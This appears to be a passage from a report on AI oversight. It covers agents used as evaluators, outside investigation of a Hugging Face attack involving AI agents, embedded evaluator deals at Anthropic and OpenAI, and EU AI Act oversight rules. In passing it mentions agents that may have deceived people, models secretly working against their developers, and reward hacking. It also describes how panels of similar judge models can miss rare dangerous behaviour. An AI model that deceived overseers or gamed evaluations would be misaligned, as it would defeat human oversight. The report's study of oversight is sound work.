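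One objection to using agents as evaluators is that they can be wrong, so each needs an evaluator, which needs its own evaluator, and so on. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues agree that the tools "themselves require evaluation". Kirgis and colleagues also object that reading million-token traces several times is expensive, and that an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more by running extra tasks.

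Kirgis and colleagues reply that a model can be an unreliable agent and still a competent reader, because looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also argue that reading takes relatively little compute, since the judge goes through the full text only a few times while people refine the rubric, and that people learn more from a close reading of a few traces than from additional runs.

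The reply about reading is convincing for narrow questions but less so for broad ones. The scanner built by Dubois and colleagues did very well at determining whether an agent refused a task, but on the TRAIL benchmark GPT-5.6 Sol often gave incorrect answers about where a run went wrong.

The regress can also end. Some verdicts can be settled by a check that needs no further judgement, such as running a test or finding a payment in the bank's records. For others, a person can check a random sample. That person may also be wrong, but the same is true when people do all the evaluating.

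The more serious objection is that similar models share faults, which limits what a second evaluator or a panel of judges can add. Random human checks help because people review cases whether or not the models disagreed. But these checks reliably find only fairly common faults. If all the available models overlook the same rare and dangerous behaviour, neither a panel nor a human check of 300 random cases is likely to reveal it.

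Delegating evaluation to an agent is easiest to justify when the agent is looking for problems, because a person can confirm what it finds and even an imperfect search finds more than no search. Relying on an agent's report that a large system has no serious problems is much harder to justify.

### Access for outsiders

Named people inside a company may still want to release the product, which gives them a reason to accept weak evidence. On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a way for independent researchers to investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that outsiders should lead the most serious investigations or at least review them in depth.

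METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they tried to deceive people. It also wants investigators to look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the company's planned remedy would address it. This would require running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

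The investigators who visited OpenAI in August got only part of this access. They eventually had most of the relevant transcripts, but they couldn't run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had also restricted its own researchers' access to that model. So the investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't test what it would do in a slightly different situation.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also need to be present before anything goes wrong. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development. Testing a model alone also can't reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

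In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. By late November, both companies had started, on quite different terms:

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
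| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Reports can't rely on staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to the facts or Apollo confirms them independently |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers a single training run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

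Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. These terms are clearly better than those for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI had to approve the post before publication.

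OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's staff will evaluate OpenAI's own evaluations, a task close to the regress problem. Their *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will examine how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

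Critics say this falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

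The criticism seems right about the current terms, since an evaluator who can't read internal messages has less access than an employee. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the projects as a first step. A narrow project can produce good evidence about the specific claim it tests.

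Anthropic's terms are closer to what it promised, but both companies still choose their evaluators. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one conflict of interest. But METR still relies on the companies for access, which a company could withdraw if it disliked METR's conclusions.

### What the law requires

These arrangements are voluntary. Article 14 of the EU AI Act legally requires human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must generally confirm a match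 before anyone acts on it.

Under the EU AI Act, a refund agent wouldn't normally be high-risk, and neither would an evaluator that only tests it. An evaluator that graded students' exams probably would be. The Act can exempt a system that only does preparatory work for such an assessment, so it can matter legally whether an agent prepares the evidence or makes the decision.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will require oversight in proportion to the risks but won't set the number of verdicts to check, so a company will have to choose its own sample and defend that choice.
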